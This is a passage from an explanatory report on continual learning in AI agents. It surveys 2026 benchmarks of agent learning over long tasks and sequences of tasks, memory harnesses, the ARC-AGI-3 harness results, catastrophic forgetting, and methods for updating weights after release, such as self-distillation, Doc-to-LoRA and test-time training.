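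It also measures how quickly agents learn, not how long they continue to learn. The table gives a rough indication of how long they continue. After two hours, four of the five models had reached 75% or 76% of their 12-hour scores, although those scores ranged from 31.0 to 51.3. The fifth, GLM-5.1, had reached only 70%, so it made a larger share of its progress later than the two strongest models did. If better models had longer learning horizons, they should have made a larger share of their progress later. Instead, they scored higher at every point but levelled off at about the same rate as weaker ones. The models come from different developers and used different context windows, so this is far from a controlled test of scale, but it is evidence against inferring a longer learning horizon from a higher score.

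### What the ceiling implies for longer work

If the formula for Opus 4.8 held indefinitely, a month of uninterrupted work would raise its average only about 3 points above its 12-hour score. The fitted ceiling is 54.5, so almost half of the available points would remain out of reach. Such an agent could be very useful in its first hours on a new task but improve very little over the rest of the month.

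That result is not a reliable forecast for a month of work. ByteDance continued some runs for 28 hours with four models on 80 tasks, and for 72 hours with two models on 18 tasks, and found the same shape of curve. This supports the view that progress levels off over a few days. But the paper cautions that the ceiling isn't absolute, because longer work might allow approaches that a short run can't reach. The curve is also an average, so it could hide a few late breakthroughs among many tasks where the agent has stopped improving.

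Reaching a ceiling on one task also doesn't mean that an agent has stopped learning. An accountant who has done a set of accounts as well as she can will gain little from another week on them, but she may do the next set much faster. *EdgeBench* can't detect this kind of improvement because it doesn't erase anything during a task or carry anything over to another.

It is also unclear whether people would do better on the same tasks. ByteDance Seed reports that human experts spent an average of 57.2 hours on each task, and up to 320 hours, but it has these records for only some of the tasks. The figures measure time spent, not the experts' scores after 2, 12 and 50 hours. An expert might have reached 30 points after 12 hours and 90 after 57, or done most of the useful work on the first day. Only the first pattern would show that people keep improving after agents level off.

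Results from other tasks suggest that people do have an advantage. In *UltraHorizon*, agents had to discover hidden rules through long series of experiments, with more than 400 tool calls per run in the hardest setting. This task comes closer to learning something new than most programming tasks do, because the agents can't know the rules in advance. People scored much higher than the agents, and the paper reports that simple scaling failed.

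*EdgeBench* also discusses a programming contest in which agents stopped improving while strong human contestants continued. The agents had 24 hours, and the people had the two weeks of the original contest. ByteDance's own tasks lack a human curve like this one, but it covers a single contest and the people were its top finishers. Selecting people by their final rank favours those who kept improving over those who got stuck after a day. ByteDance adds that the human curve looks nearly straight and may be the early part of an S-curve that levels off later.

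## Measurements of agents across sequences of tasks

An agent in *EdgeBench* could build on its own half-finished program, so its rising score reflected both accumulated work and learning. A series of separate tasks is a stricter test of learning, because earlier tasks help with later ones mainly through what the agent learned from them. In several 2026 tests, researchers gave agents related tasks in order, kept the weights fixed, and let each agent carry its history, notes or files from one task to the next.

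### Subtracting what the model could already do

A high score on such a series isn't evidence of learning, because a strong model may do every task well from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each agent twice. In one run it kept its experience, and in the other they reset it before every task. The gain on a task is

gain = score with experience − score after a reset

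Whatever makes a task easy or hard for an agent affects both scores, so the difference isolates the contribution of experience. To compare tasks with different scoring scales, the researchers divide by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with experience − average after resets) / (maximum − average after resets)

Suppose the maximum score is 1. One model averages 0.80 after resets and 0.82 with experience, while another averages 0.40 and 0.64. The first model scores higher but gained only 10% of the available improvement, while the second gained 40%.

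Researchers can't measure learning across tasks by putting an existing benchmark's problems in a row. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) points out that the designers of those benchmarks made the problems independent, so solving the first nine helps little with the tenth. The tasks in Continual Learning Bench share a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training, and the feedback on each task helps with later ones.

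The benchmark covers software engineering, database queries, radio monitoring, epidemiology, sales forecasting and poker. In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have uninformative names, and some list prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it makes. If it remembers how the database works, it should soon need far fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so the agent has to discard what no longer applies.

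The best of the twelve systems tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window and no other memory, had a normalised gain of 25.4%. Experience clearly helped it in sales forecasting and in radio monitoring, where it had to remember transmitters that had gone silent. In epidemiology, software engineering and poker, its scores were almost the same with and without experience. Experts had judged the patterns in every series learnable, but their judgment is weaker evidence than a measured human learning curve would be.

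A different benchmark has a similar name, CL-bench. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026), it tests whether a model can apply new knowledge and rules that the researchers supply in its context. The model doesn't have to discover anything over a series of tasks.

### A long series without a reset

*Continual Learning Exam* is a benchmark of 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one to unlock the next. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor. The agent works out what an upgrade would involve, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fix to the old version, checks its security, and writes notices for customers. The later levels draw on findings from the earlier ones. The CLE Team ran 17 combinations of model and harness through all 120 tasks in a fixed order, and the agents could keep their notes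 throughout.

In the first trial, agents had one attempt at each level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which part of the assessment it had failed and could try once more. The median improvement in the share of levels passed was 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of levels in the second trial and completed all five levels in 23.3% of tasks.

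The 5.3 points measure the benefit of a hint and a second attempt, unlike Asawa and colleagues' gain. An agent could use the hint to correct its answer and remember nothing afterwards. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating what agents retained across tasks would require comparing them with agents reset before each task.

The low rate of complete tasks is also weak evidence that agents forget earlier lessons. Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels in the second trial. Of the later levels it reached, it passed 66% of second levels, 69% of third, 85% of fourth and 70% of fifth. Its pass rate did not decline steadily, although the tasks that remained were probably the ones that suited it best. The completion rate is low mainly because an agent has to pass all five levels to complete a task. The grading is also strict, since an agent has to meet every item on a checklist that averages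 27 items per level. The automated grader agreed with people on 96.9% of items, but over 27 items even rare mistakes can turn a pass into a fail.

### How notes and memory files work

The simplest way to give an agent with fixed weights a memory is to keep its full history in the context window. If the history gets too long, the harness can delete the oldest part or have the model summarise it (compaction). The model can also keep a notepad, which it updates at each step and the harness inserts at the start of the next. Other systems store many separate items. Mem0 extracts facts at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant to the current step. ACE keeps a playbook of advice and revises it after each task.

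Asawa and colleagues compared these methods on Continual Learning Bench. The table shows normalised gains as percentages. The coding harness was Claude Code for Sonnet 4.6 and Codex for GPT-5.4.

| Model | Full history | Notepad | Coding harness | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | 23.9 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | 14.6 | 20.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | – | – | – |

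The paper concludes that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems, but it is safer to conclude that the more elaborate systems had no reliable advantage across a few dozen tasks. Plain history had the higher total scores with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but Mem0 matched its gain with GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro had both a higher total score and a higher gain with a notepad than with plain history, though the margins of error overlap. ACE also cost more than three times as much to run as plain history.

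Asawa acknowledges that these series may be too short to test the limits of the context window by much. A full record of months of work would be far too long to fit, so an agent would have to condense its experience, and many of the failures occur at that step.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 new text games with hidden, often counterintuitive rules. In one, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. An agent plays each game five or ten times, and its learning gain is its average score in the last few attempts minus its average in the first few. Moonshot's Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points when it remembered nothing between attempts and 16.9 when its prompt contained complete records of earlier attempts. Four systems that condensed the records gained between 1.8 and 14.8 points. But with Opus 5, complete records were no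 better than the two best of these systems.

One of the four, Agent Workflow Memory, stores procedures only from successful attempts. It gained 4.8 points with Kimi K3 and 0.7 with Opus 5, which suggests that failures contain much of what an agent needs to learn. But an agent can also draw too broad a rule from a failure. In a game about making gems, Opus 5 tried one combination of ingredients without success. Its memory system then added a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. The model could have seen from the complete record that the rule rested on a single failure. Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the evidence behind it, so the agent can revise the rule later.

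Other failures arise when an agent uses its memory. In the sales series, a model learned that its forecast was too high and lowered it, then learned that the new forecast was too low. It returned to the original forecast, whereas a person would probably have tried something in between. In the epidemiology series, an agent with a notepad dismissed relevant definitions because it thought they belonged to a different study. Asawa calls the sales error a failure of stability (retaining old lessons) and the epidemiology error a failure of plasticity (taking in new ones).

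The researchers measured stability on the first task after conditions changed, when an agent could rely only on earlier lessons. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on these tasks, and its overall gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad learned more stably than any other system, although it gained less in total than it did with its full history. In a job that keeps changing, stability may matter more than the total gain over a short series.

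Opus 5 got its best results in the games with harnesses that let it decide how to use its experience. Its learning gain was 11.4 points with complete records in the prompt, 21.3 in OpenCode, a harness with files and programming tools, and 27.1 in Claude Code. OpenCode and Claude Code let the model reread old feedback or write a program to analyse it before making a move. Since the weights were the same, a test that uses only one harness can greatly underestimate how well a model learns.

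### A head start or better work?

Experience can make an agent faster without improving its final result. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with series of three to five machine learning problems, typically allowing 30 minutes for each. In some series, the agent had to predict something different from the same dataset each time. In others, it forecast traffic or electricity data from different places. The researchers compared five agents that kept their sessions and files between problems with copies that were reset before each one. They scored every solution on hidden tests afterwards.

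A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced agents led their reset copies by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, their lead was 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 produced clearly better final solutions with experience, scoring an average of 7.6 points higher. The other four agents finished within a point of their reset copies.

The early lead came mostly from producing a first working solution sooner. Experience saved Kimi K3 about nine minutes here. When the researchers measured progress only from the first working solution and subtracted its score, no agent kept an advantage, so experience did not generally improve how well the agents developed a solution afterwards. Saving nine minutes out of 30 would still be valuable in a job, though some of the saving may have come from reusing old code.

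The smaller gains may be due to chance. Qin and colleagues repeated the full comparison only with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its gain on their combined measure of speed and quality varied by up to 7.1 points between runs. The average gain on this measure was 6.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0 for GPT-5.4. The gains for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6, both about 21 points, are much less likely to be due to chance.

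A further experiment tested whether the lessons themselves helped. Every agent started each problem in a new session and could learn about earlier ones only from "insight cards" that agents had written. Each card recorded a claim, the evidence for it, the agent's confidence, and when the advice might fail. Some agents received cards from earlier problems in the same series, some received cards from an unrelated series, and some received none. For three of the four models, relevant cards led to better first solutions than unrelated cards did, but made the search for good solutions less efficient. For Sonnet 4.6, relevant cards led to worse first solutions but a more efficient search. Relevant cards didn't consistently improve the final results, and for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 unrelated cards helped about as much, so the useful content may have been general advice about doing research. The experiment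 covered only one series, so it is weak evidence about notes in general.

Qin and colleagues also report that the advantage of experience grew over the series of problems that shared a dataset. Cumulative learning would produce this pattern, but a series of five half-hour problems is too short to show how long the growth would continue.

### Learning the rule or remembering the move

An agent that improves when it repeats a task may have learned how the task works, or it may only remember which moves succeeded. To tell these apart, Li, Qiu and colleagues changed the characters, objects or layout of some games between attempts while keeping the underlying rules. They compared how fast scores rose in these games with how fast they rose in versions where nothing changed.

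Claude Sonnet 5 learned the fastest of seven models when nothing changed between attempts, improving by 4.9 points per attempt. When the details changed, its rate fell to 2.2, the second lowest of the seven, while Opus 5's rate fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In a game about pleasing bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Some weaker agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

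Here too, the result depended on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 3.7 to 1.8 in OpenCode but rose slightly in Codex, from 2.5 to 2.7. A model's ability to generalise from experience can therefore depend on the software that manages that experience.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The best-known test of learning in unfamiliar surroundings is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of visual puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must discover the controls and the goal without instructions. Each game has at least six levels. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the first level serves as a tutorial and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. A game is thus a short series of related tasks, which people can finish within about 20 minutes.

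The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. If an agent needs more actions than the human baseline, its credit for a level is

credit = (human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that takes 40 actions where people take 20 gets only 25% of the credit, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). Later levels count for more, according to *Schema* (2026). Thinking and tool use don't count as actions, so the score measures how much experience an agent needs but not how much computation it uses.

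In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1%. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports, and Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with another one, called the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for different amounts of reasoning:

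| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from earlier turns and compacts long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises that Astra did better in the Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. Extra effort made little difference when the harness preserved the earlier reasoning. Without that reasoning, Astra had to work out much of the game again.

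OpenAI had seen the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead of deleting old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their official scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found a similar effect.

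Much of the apparent inability to learn therefore came from losing information between turns. This supports the loose reading of scale alone, because the weights were the same and neither harness updated them. Astra's notes were also a poor substitute for its reasoning. At maximum effort, its score fell by more than a third when it had to rely on them. Part of this drop may be due to unfamiliar conditions, since OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. Compaction also discards detail, but the Adapter's high scores show that it can work well over the length of a game.

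With the Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It can evidently learn an unfamiliar game at least as efficiently as a typical person, which no model could do when the benchmark appeared. But the result covers only short games with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't consider it proof of general intelligence.

Practice on similar games may also have contributed. The Foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on many puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. Keeping the official test games private prevents models from memorising them but can't prevent this kind of practice. Like Harlow's monkeys at the end of their training, a model that had practised widely would still be learning each new game. But its score would be a weaker guide to its performance in fields where developers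 can't generate practice problems.

High scores on the public games need more caution. The Decoder reports that with a harness built for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Strands Agents, an agent software project, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the project's harness. That score is self-reported, so it isn't comparable with scores from ARC Prize's tests on private games.

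### Do stronger models learn more?

The games in Learn2Play Bench provide the clearest evidence that scaling language models produces meta-learning over long horizons. The table compares eleven models in the same harness, OpenCode, by their average score over all attempts and their learning gain.

| Model | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | 23.8 |
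| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.2 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 39.9 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.2 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.6 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Li, Qiu and colleagues stress that Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, while Qwen 3.8 Max improved most. Across all the models, though, average score and improvement have a correlation of about 0.87. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the average includes the later attempts, so improvement raises it. Subtracting half the gain from the average gives a rough starting score, which still has a correlation of about 0.8 with the gain. The stronger models therefore tended to start higher and also learn more.

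The results were different on the research problems, where experience raised Sonnet 4.6's final score by 7.6 points, while Opus 5's fell by 0.9. Without experience, Opus averaged 79.9 points and Sonnet averaged 70.3. Qin and colleagues suggest that stronger models had less room to benefit because they already produced good solutions after a reset. Similarly, in *Continual Learning Exam*, feedback and a second attempt raised Sonnet 5's score by 13.2 percentage points and Opus 5's by 5.5.

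The difference probably depends on how much prior knowledge can replace learning. A strong model can already forecast traffic in many ways, so it learns little from an earlier forecasting problem. But it can learn that stealing lunches leads to promotion only from the tasks themselves. On this account, stronger models learn more than weaker ones, but only from lessons that are new to them.

Continual Learning Bench doesn't fit this explanation well. It also tests lessons that models couldn't already know, yet with full histories Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%, though their margins of error overlap. Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4% and the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, and their margins of error don't overlap. In both pairs, the more expensive model also had the lower total score. A model that is better on general tests isn't necessarily better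 at these tasks.

The models differ in more than scale, as in *EdgeBench*, so none of these comparisons can test the strict reading. ORBIT showed that a small amount of targeted training can make a large difference.

The games also don't show that people are still better at this kind of learning. The best of the 21 to 30 students who tried each game reached an average peak of 84.3 points, compared with 80.1 for Opus 5.5 in OpenCode and 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. But the researchers chose the best student for each game after seeing the scores, while each agent's figure is an average over three runs. The five best students in each game had a lower average peak than Opus 5.5 and a smaller learning gain. People varied their strategies more. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, the top three students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with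 22% for agents. Varying strategies could matter more in a longer series, where an agent would lose more by settling for a mediocre one.

Most of these series are also too short to show how long an agent can keep improving. The games end after ten attempts at most, and the research series after five problems. The runs in *Continual Learning Exam* were much longer. Gemini 3.7 Flash, in the Hermes-Agent harness, worked for about 102 hours on the 120 tasks with feedback. However, there was no reset run to show how much of its performance came from experience.

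## Experiments in updating weights after release

The agents in these tests kept their experience in a history or a set of notes and reread it for every task. Developers could instead train the lessons into the model's weights. A longer history increases the computation needed for each new token, but training more lessons into the weights does not. Weights may also store skills that nobody can write down. And if Byrnes is right about frozen weights, a model's weights have to change before it can build one new idea on another.

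The 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the opposing view. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become productive. If a context window could hold six months of experience, nobody would need to train that experience into the weights.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network on something new can destroy what it learned before. Suppose a program estimates delivery prices by adding two charges, one for shipping and one for insurance. Both start at zero. The developer first trains the program on insured parcels, which cost $10. Each correction raises both charges equally, so the program settles on $5 for each. The developer then trains it on uninsured parcels, which cost $8. Only the shipping charge affects these predictions, so it rises to $8 while the insurance charge stays at $5. The program now prices uninsured parcels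 correctly but gives $13 instead of $10 for insured ones.

The program could have learned both tasks, since charges of $8 and $2 give the right price in both cases. Training on the two kinds of parcel together would have produced those charges. But the second round of training didn't penalise errors on the first task. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. Transformer reports that researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and that it is just as inevitable in modern language models.

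IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three kinds of remedy. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. Regularisation limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In the example, both charges matter for insured parcels, so protecting them would also make the new lesson harder to learn. The third remedy adds capacity for each new skill.

Replay requires the original training data, which people who update a model often don't have. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting that occurs without replay to tokens missing from the new text. Each training step lowers the scores of all tokens except the correct one, so a token that never appears only has its score lowered. A small change to the training algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable. Repairing the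 affected numbers after training recovered less than 5%.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models forget less, so developers can't count on scale to prevent forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that larger models do forget less, but found no such benefit in Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights fine-tuned on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but at every size, high accuracy on the new task came with substantial losses on older ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a study in which larger models forgot more.

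### Choosing the lessons and paying for them

Even if new lessons never damaged old ones, someone would still have to choose what to train on. A day in an office contains a few useful lessons among many irrelevant details and some mistakes. Sun and colleagues' simulations suggested that storing everything makes a learner worse when its experience is noisy.

Reinforcement learning also relies on repetition. A developer can have a thousand copies of a model attempt the same programming problem. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* calls such problems "grindable" and argues that being able to repeat a problem matters as much as being able to check the answer. A customer's complaint happens only once, so a developer can't test a thousand replies to see which works best.

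Separate weights for every user would also be expensive, because developers keep costs down by serving many users with one copy of a model. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 284 billion weights takes up 568 gigabytes. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that people trust today's models partly because their weights don't change. A model that kept learning might behave differently for different users, which would make it harder to keep consistent and secure.

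### Training a model on its own answers

One way to move a lesson into the weights is context distillation, which uses two copies of the same model. The teacher has a document in its context window and answers questions about it. The developer trains the student to give the same answers without the document, by changing the student's weights θ′ to minimise

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) )

where c is the document, x is a question, y is an answer and θ stands for the teacher's weights. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

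*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement to teach skills. The teacher receives an expert's demonstration, while the student receives only the task. The student produces its own answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. Ordinary fine-tuning would instead train the student to copy the expert's answer.

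The difference matters because, according to *RL's Razor*, a model forgets more when training moves its behaviour on the new task further from where it started. The student's own answers are already close to its normal behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues report that their method led to higher accuracy on new tasks than ordinary fine-tuning, with much less forgetting. In one experiment, a single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

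An agent at work rarely has an expert's solution, but it does get feedback. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) therefore gives the teacher feedback such as the error message from a failed program. After training on programming problems, the model balanced new skills and old abilities better than one trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers taught the model less and caused more forgetting. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) is more cautious about this family of methods and describes near-seamless continual learning as a claim rather than an established result.

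In all these methods, the teacher can pass on only what the model can already do with the material in its context window. If the model can't follow a linear algebra textbook, its answers about the book will make poor training data. But the process can be repeated. A model that followed only the first chapter could absorb it, then read the second with weights that already contain the idea of a matrix. This would get around the depth limit Byrnes describes. Experiments in which a model learns a series of separate skills don't test this possibility, because the later skills may not depend on the earlier ones.

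### Networks that write weight updates

Distilling each document separately is slow. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin et al., 2026) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the weight changes in one pass.

The changes take the form of a LoRA adapter, a compact update that the software adds to the original weights. A full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights would contain about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA instead produces the update by multiplying two thin tables, such as 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain about 66,000 numbers.

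The base model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 billion weights, first processes the document. The hypernetwork then turns the vectors from each of the model's layers into an adapter. The researchers trained only the hypernetwork, by comparing the adapted model's answers with those of the original model when it had the document in its context. After training on millions of examples, the hypernetwork could generate adapters for new documents. This is meta-learning in which the inner loop changes weights.

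The table shows results for 100 passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Each score is a percentage of the original model's score with the passage in its context window.

| Method | Relative score | Seconds per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 98.8 | 8.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6 | 0.09 |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 65.0 | 631 |
| Distillation on 50 generated questions | 60.1 | 312 |
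| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 50.6 | 129 |

The first method is only an upper limit, since nobody knows in advance what a user will ask. Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation on hundreds or thousands of questions would outperform Doc-to-LoRA, but it would take far longer. Doc-to-LoRA also worked on texts longer than those it was trained on. In a simple test, a hypernetwork trained on passages of up to 256 tokens could store a four-digit number hidden in a text of 40,000 tokens.

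The original weights stay the same, so removing the adapter restores the old model. While the adapter is in place, the model may treat every question as if it were about the document. The researchers think their training could have caused this bias. Lessons stored in separate adapters also don't accumulate automatically. An agent that wrote one adapter each workday would have about 200 after a year and would need a way to select or combine them.

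In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. To save money, they did much of the training on five models with 1 to 3 billion weights, then fitted the hypernetwork to the large one. They tested whether the large model could reproduce unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. Given the correct text up to each point, it correctly predicted 84.9% of the next tokens with the adapter and 63.4% without it.

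The benefit nearly disappeared at 8,192 tokens. At 16,384, the adapted model predicted only 22% to 25% of tokens correctly, far fewer than the original model. Devine and colleagues, who work for the company that developed the method, tested only reproduction, not whether the model could answer questions about a document or apply its contents. Their results show that the technique can work with a very large model, but not that larger models learn better from adapters.

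Both hypernetworks also depend on what the frozen model computes as it reads. If those computations don't capture a concept, the adapter is unlikely to supply it.

### Models that change as they read

In test-time training, a model continues to train on the text it receives in use. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built models that read about 1,000 tokens, measure their prediction error, and adjust some of their weights before reading more:

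new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient of the error

Attention covers only about the last 8,000 tokens, so anything useful from earlier in the text has to be stored in the updated weights. Reading 128,000 tokens involves about 128 updates, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one. The chain of dependent steps therefore grows with the length of the text, which doesn't happen when an ordinary transformer reads a text.

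The outer loop prepares the model for these updates. During training, the researchers let the model update itself on a text, measured its errors along the way, and adjusted its starting weights so that the updates would help more. In a small demonstration using a model without attention, the updates helped only slightly without this preparation, but with it the model predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

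The largest models had 3 billion weights. At every context length up to 128,000 tokens, the self-updating model predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times faster. However, most of this advantage in prediction came from early tokens, and some of it existed before the first update. The updates helped the model keep up with full attention as the text got longer, which other designs with limited attention failed to do, but its advantage over the transformer didn't grow.

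The model was also poor at remembering details. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, the model found it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for a model with full attention. Updating the weights compresses the text and discards details that seem irrelevant. A worker can forget most details but has to remember some exactly, such as a client's account number, so an agent of this kind would still need notes.

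Tandon and colleagues compared models with 125 million to 3 billion weights. The advantage over full attention shrank as models grew to about 760 million weights, then stayed roughly level. They expect it to hold at larger sizes. One drawback is that training took 3.4 times as long as normal on texts of 8,000 tokens. They gave each changing block a second set of weights that stays fixed, to protect older knowledge. They didn't test whether the model could learn one subject after another, and the model starts each new text from its original weights.

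Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) tested learning in sequence more directly in *Nested Learning*. Their architecture, Hope, divides a model's memory into blocks that update at different speeds. Fast blocks soon lose what they learned, but the model can sometimes recover part of it from slower blocks, which retain more.

In one experiment, models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English. An ordinary model that relied on in-context learning could learn either language alone. When it had to learn them one after the other, its performance fell almost to what it could do from pretraining alone. Hope did better with each added level of memory, and with three it almost matched the ordinary model's results from learning each language separately. The experiment tests forgetting, but with only two tasks.

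Hope also beat both in-context learning and elastic weight consolidation, a form of regularisation from DeepMind, when models with 3 and 8 billion weights had to learn new categories of text in stages. To see whether the design benefits from scale, Behrouz and colleagues trained two versions from scratch. Hope's average lead over a standard transformer on tests of language and common sense was 2.2 points with 760 million weights and 4.7 points with 1.3 billion. But the larger models were also trained on more than three times as much text, and these tests don't measure learning after training. Goodhart thought Google's results suggest that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce forgetting, but that they don't solve the problem.

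### The case for modest changes

Some people think developers already have most of what they need for continual learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises this possibility in its title, where "overhang" means unused potential. If the parts already exist, combining them could bring rapid progress. One commenter argues that architectures such as Hope might already be capable of crude continual learning, but that nobody would know because developers train them on books and PDFs. These contain few records of someone failing, getting feedback and improving. The commenter suggests collecting such records, using reinforcement learning to reward learning from feedback, or building a stronger tendency to learn into the architecture.

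A "prosaic" proposal would leave the weights unchanged after release. Developers would give a model one task, let it write notes, give it a second task with those notes, and reward it for success on both. Jiang and colleagues' training on written reflections is a small version of this. The proposal's advocate expects it to provide most of the benefits of continual learning without a theoretical breakthrough. It would also keep a firm's private information out of the model's weights. A more ambitious version adds occasional fine-tuning. The model would learn something in context, generate training text that contains it, and train on that text before learning something else.

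Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in August 2025 that continual learning may not be "as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. But *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a commentary from August 2026, describes continual learning in current products as based on text files and harnesses, and treats an agent whose weights update every night as a future goal. According to *Nothing Lasts Forever*, Anthropic's fixed model names refer to frozen snapshots, while OpenAI may replace the model behind some of its product names. Such a replacement changes the weights but doesn't mean the model learned from a particular user's work.

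Byrnes is unconvinced by these methods. When a commenter cited Doc-to-LoRA as evidence of progress, he called the ideas "cool" but said they didn't meet his definition of real continual learning. He also rejected the suggestion that a model could achieve continual learning of this kind through Bayesian inference in its context window. Bayesian inference can only choose among hypotheses the model can represent, and he thinks a really new concept is far outside that set.

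Doc-to-LoRA's results fit this criticism, since it succeeds when the model can answer questions about a passage it could already understand. The language experiment fits it less clearly, because the models had to learn unfamiliar words and grammar, though they already knew how languages work and could translate others. Byrnes's objection to repeated fine-tuning is weaker, because each round changes the model's weights and may let it understand something it couldn't before. It is an open question whether the model would then form new concepts or only memorise its own poor explanations.

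### What scale would contribute

If one of these systems learned a job over several months, that wouldn't confirm that scale alone is enough, because engineers would have supplied a new learning mechanism, which both the strict and the loose reading exclude. Similarly, Byrnes says that if repeated fine-tuning worked, he would credit the code that collects data and runs gradient descent, rather than the model's imitation of people who learn.

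Much of the ability to learn after release could still come from scale. In self-distillation, the training signal comes from the model's ability to use a demonstration in its context window, an ability that grew out of large-scale pretraining. Engineers add a fairly simple way to make the result last. Doc-to-LoRA leaves more to training. Its developers design the hypernetwork, which then learns how to turn a document into weight changes. In test-time training, researchers choose the update rule, and the outer loop finds starting weights that suit it.

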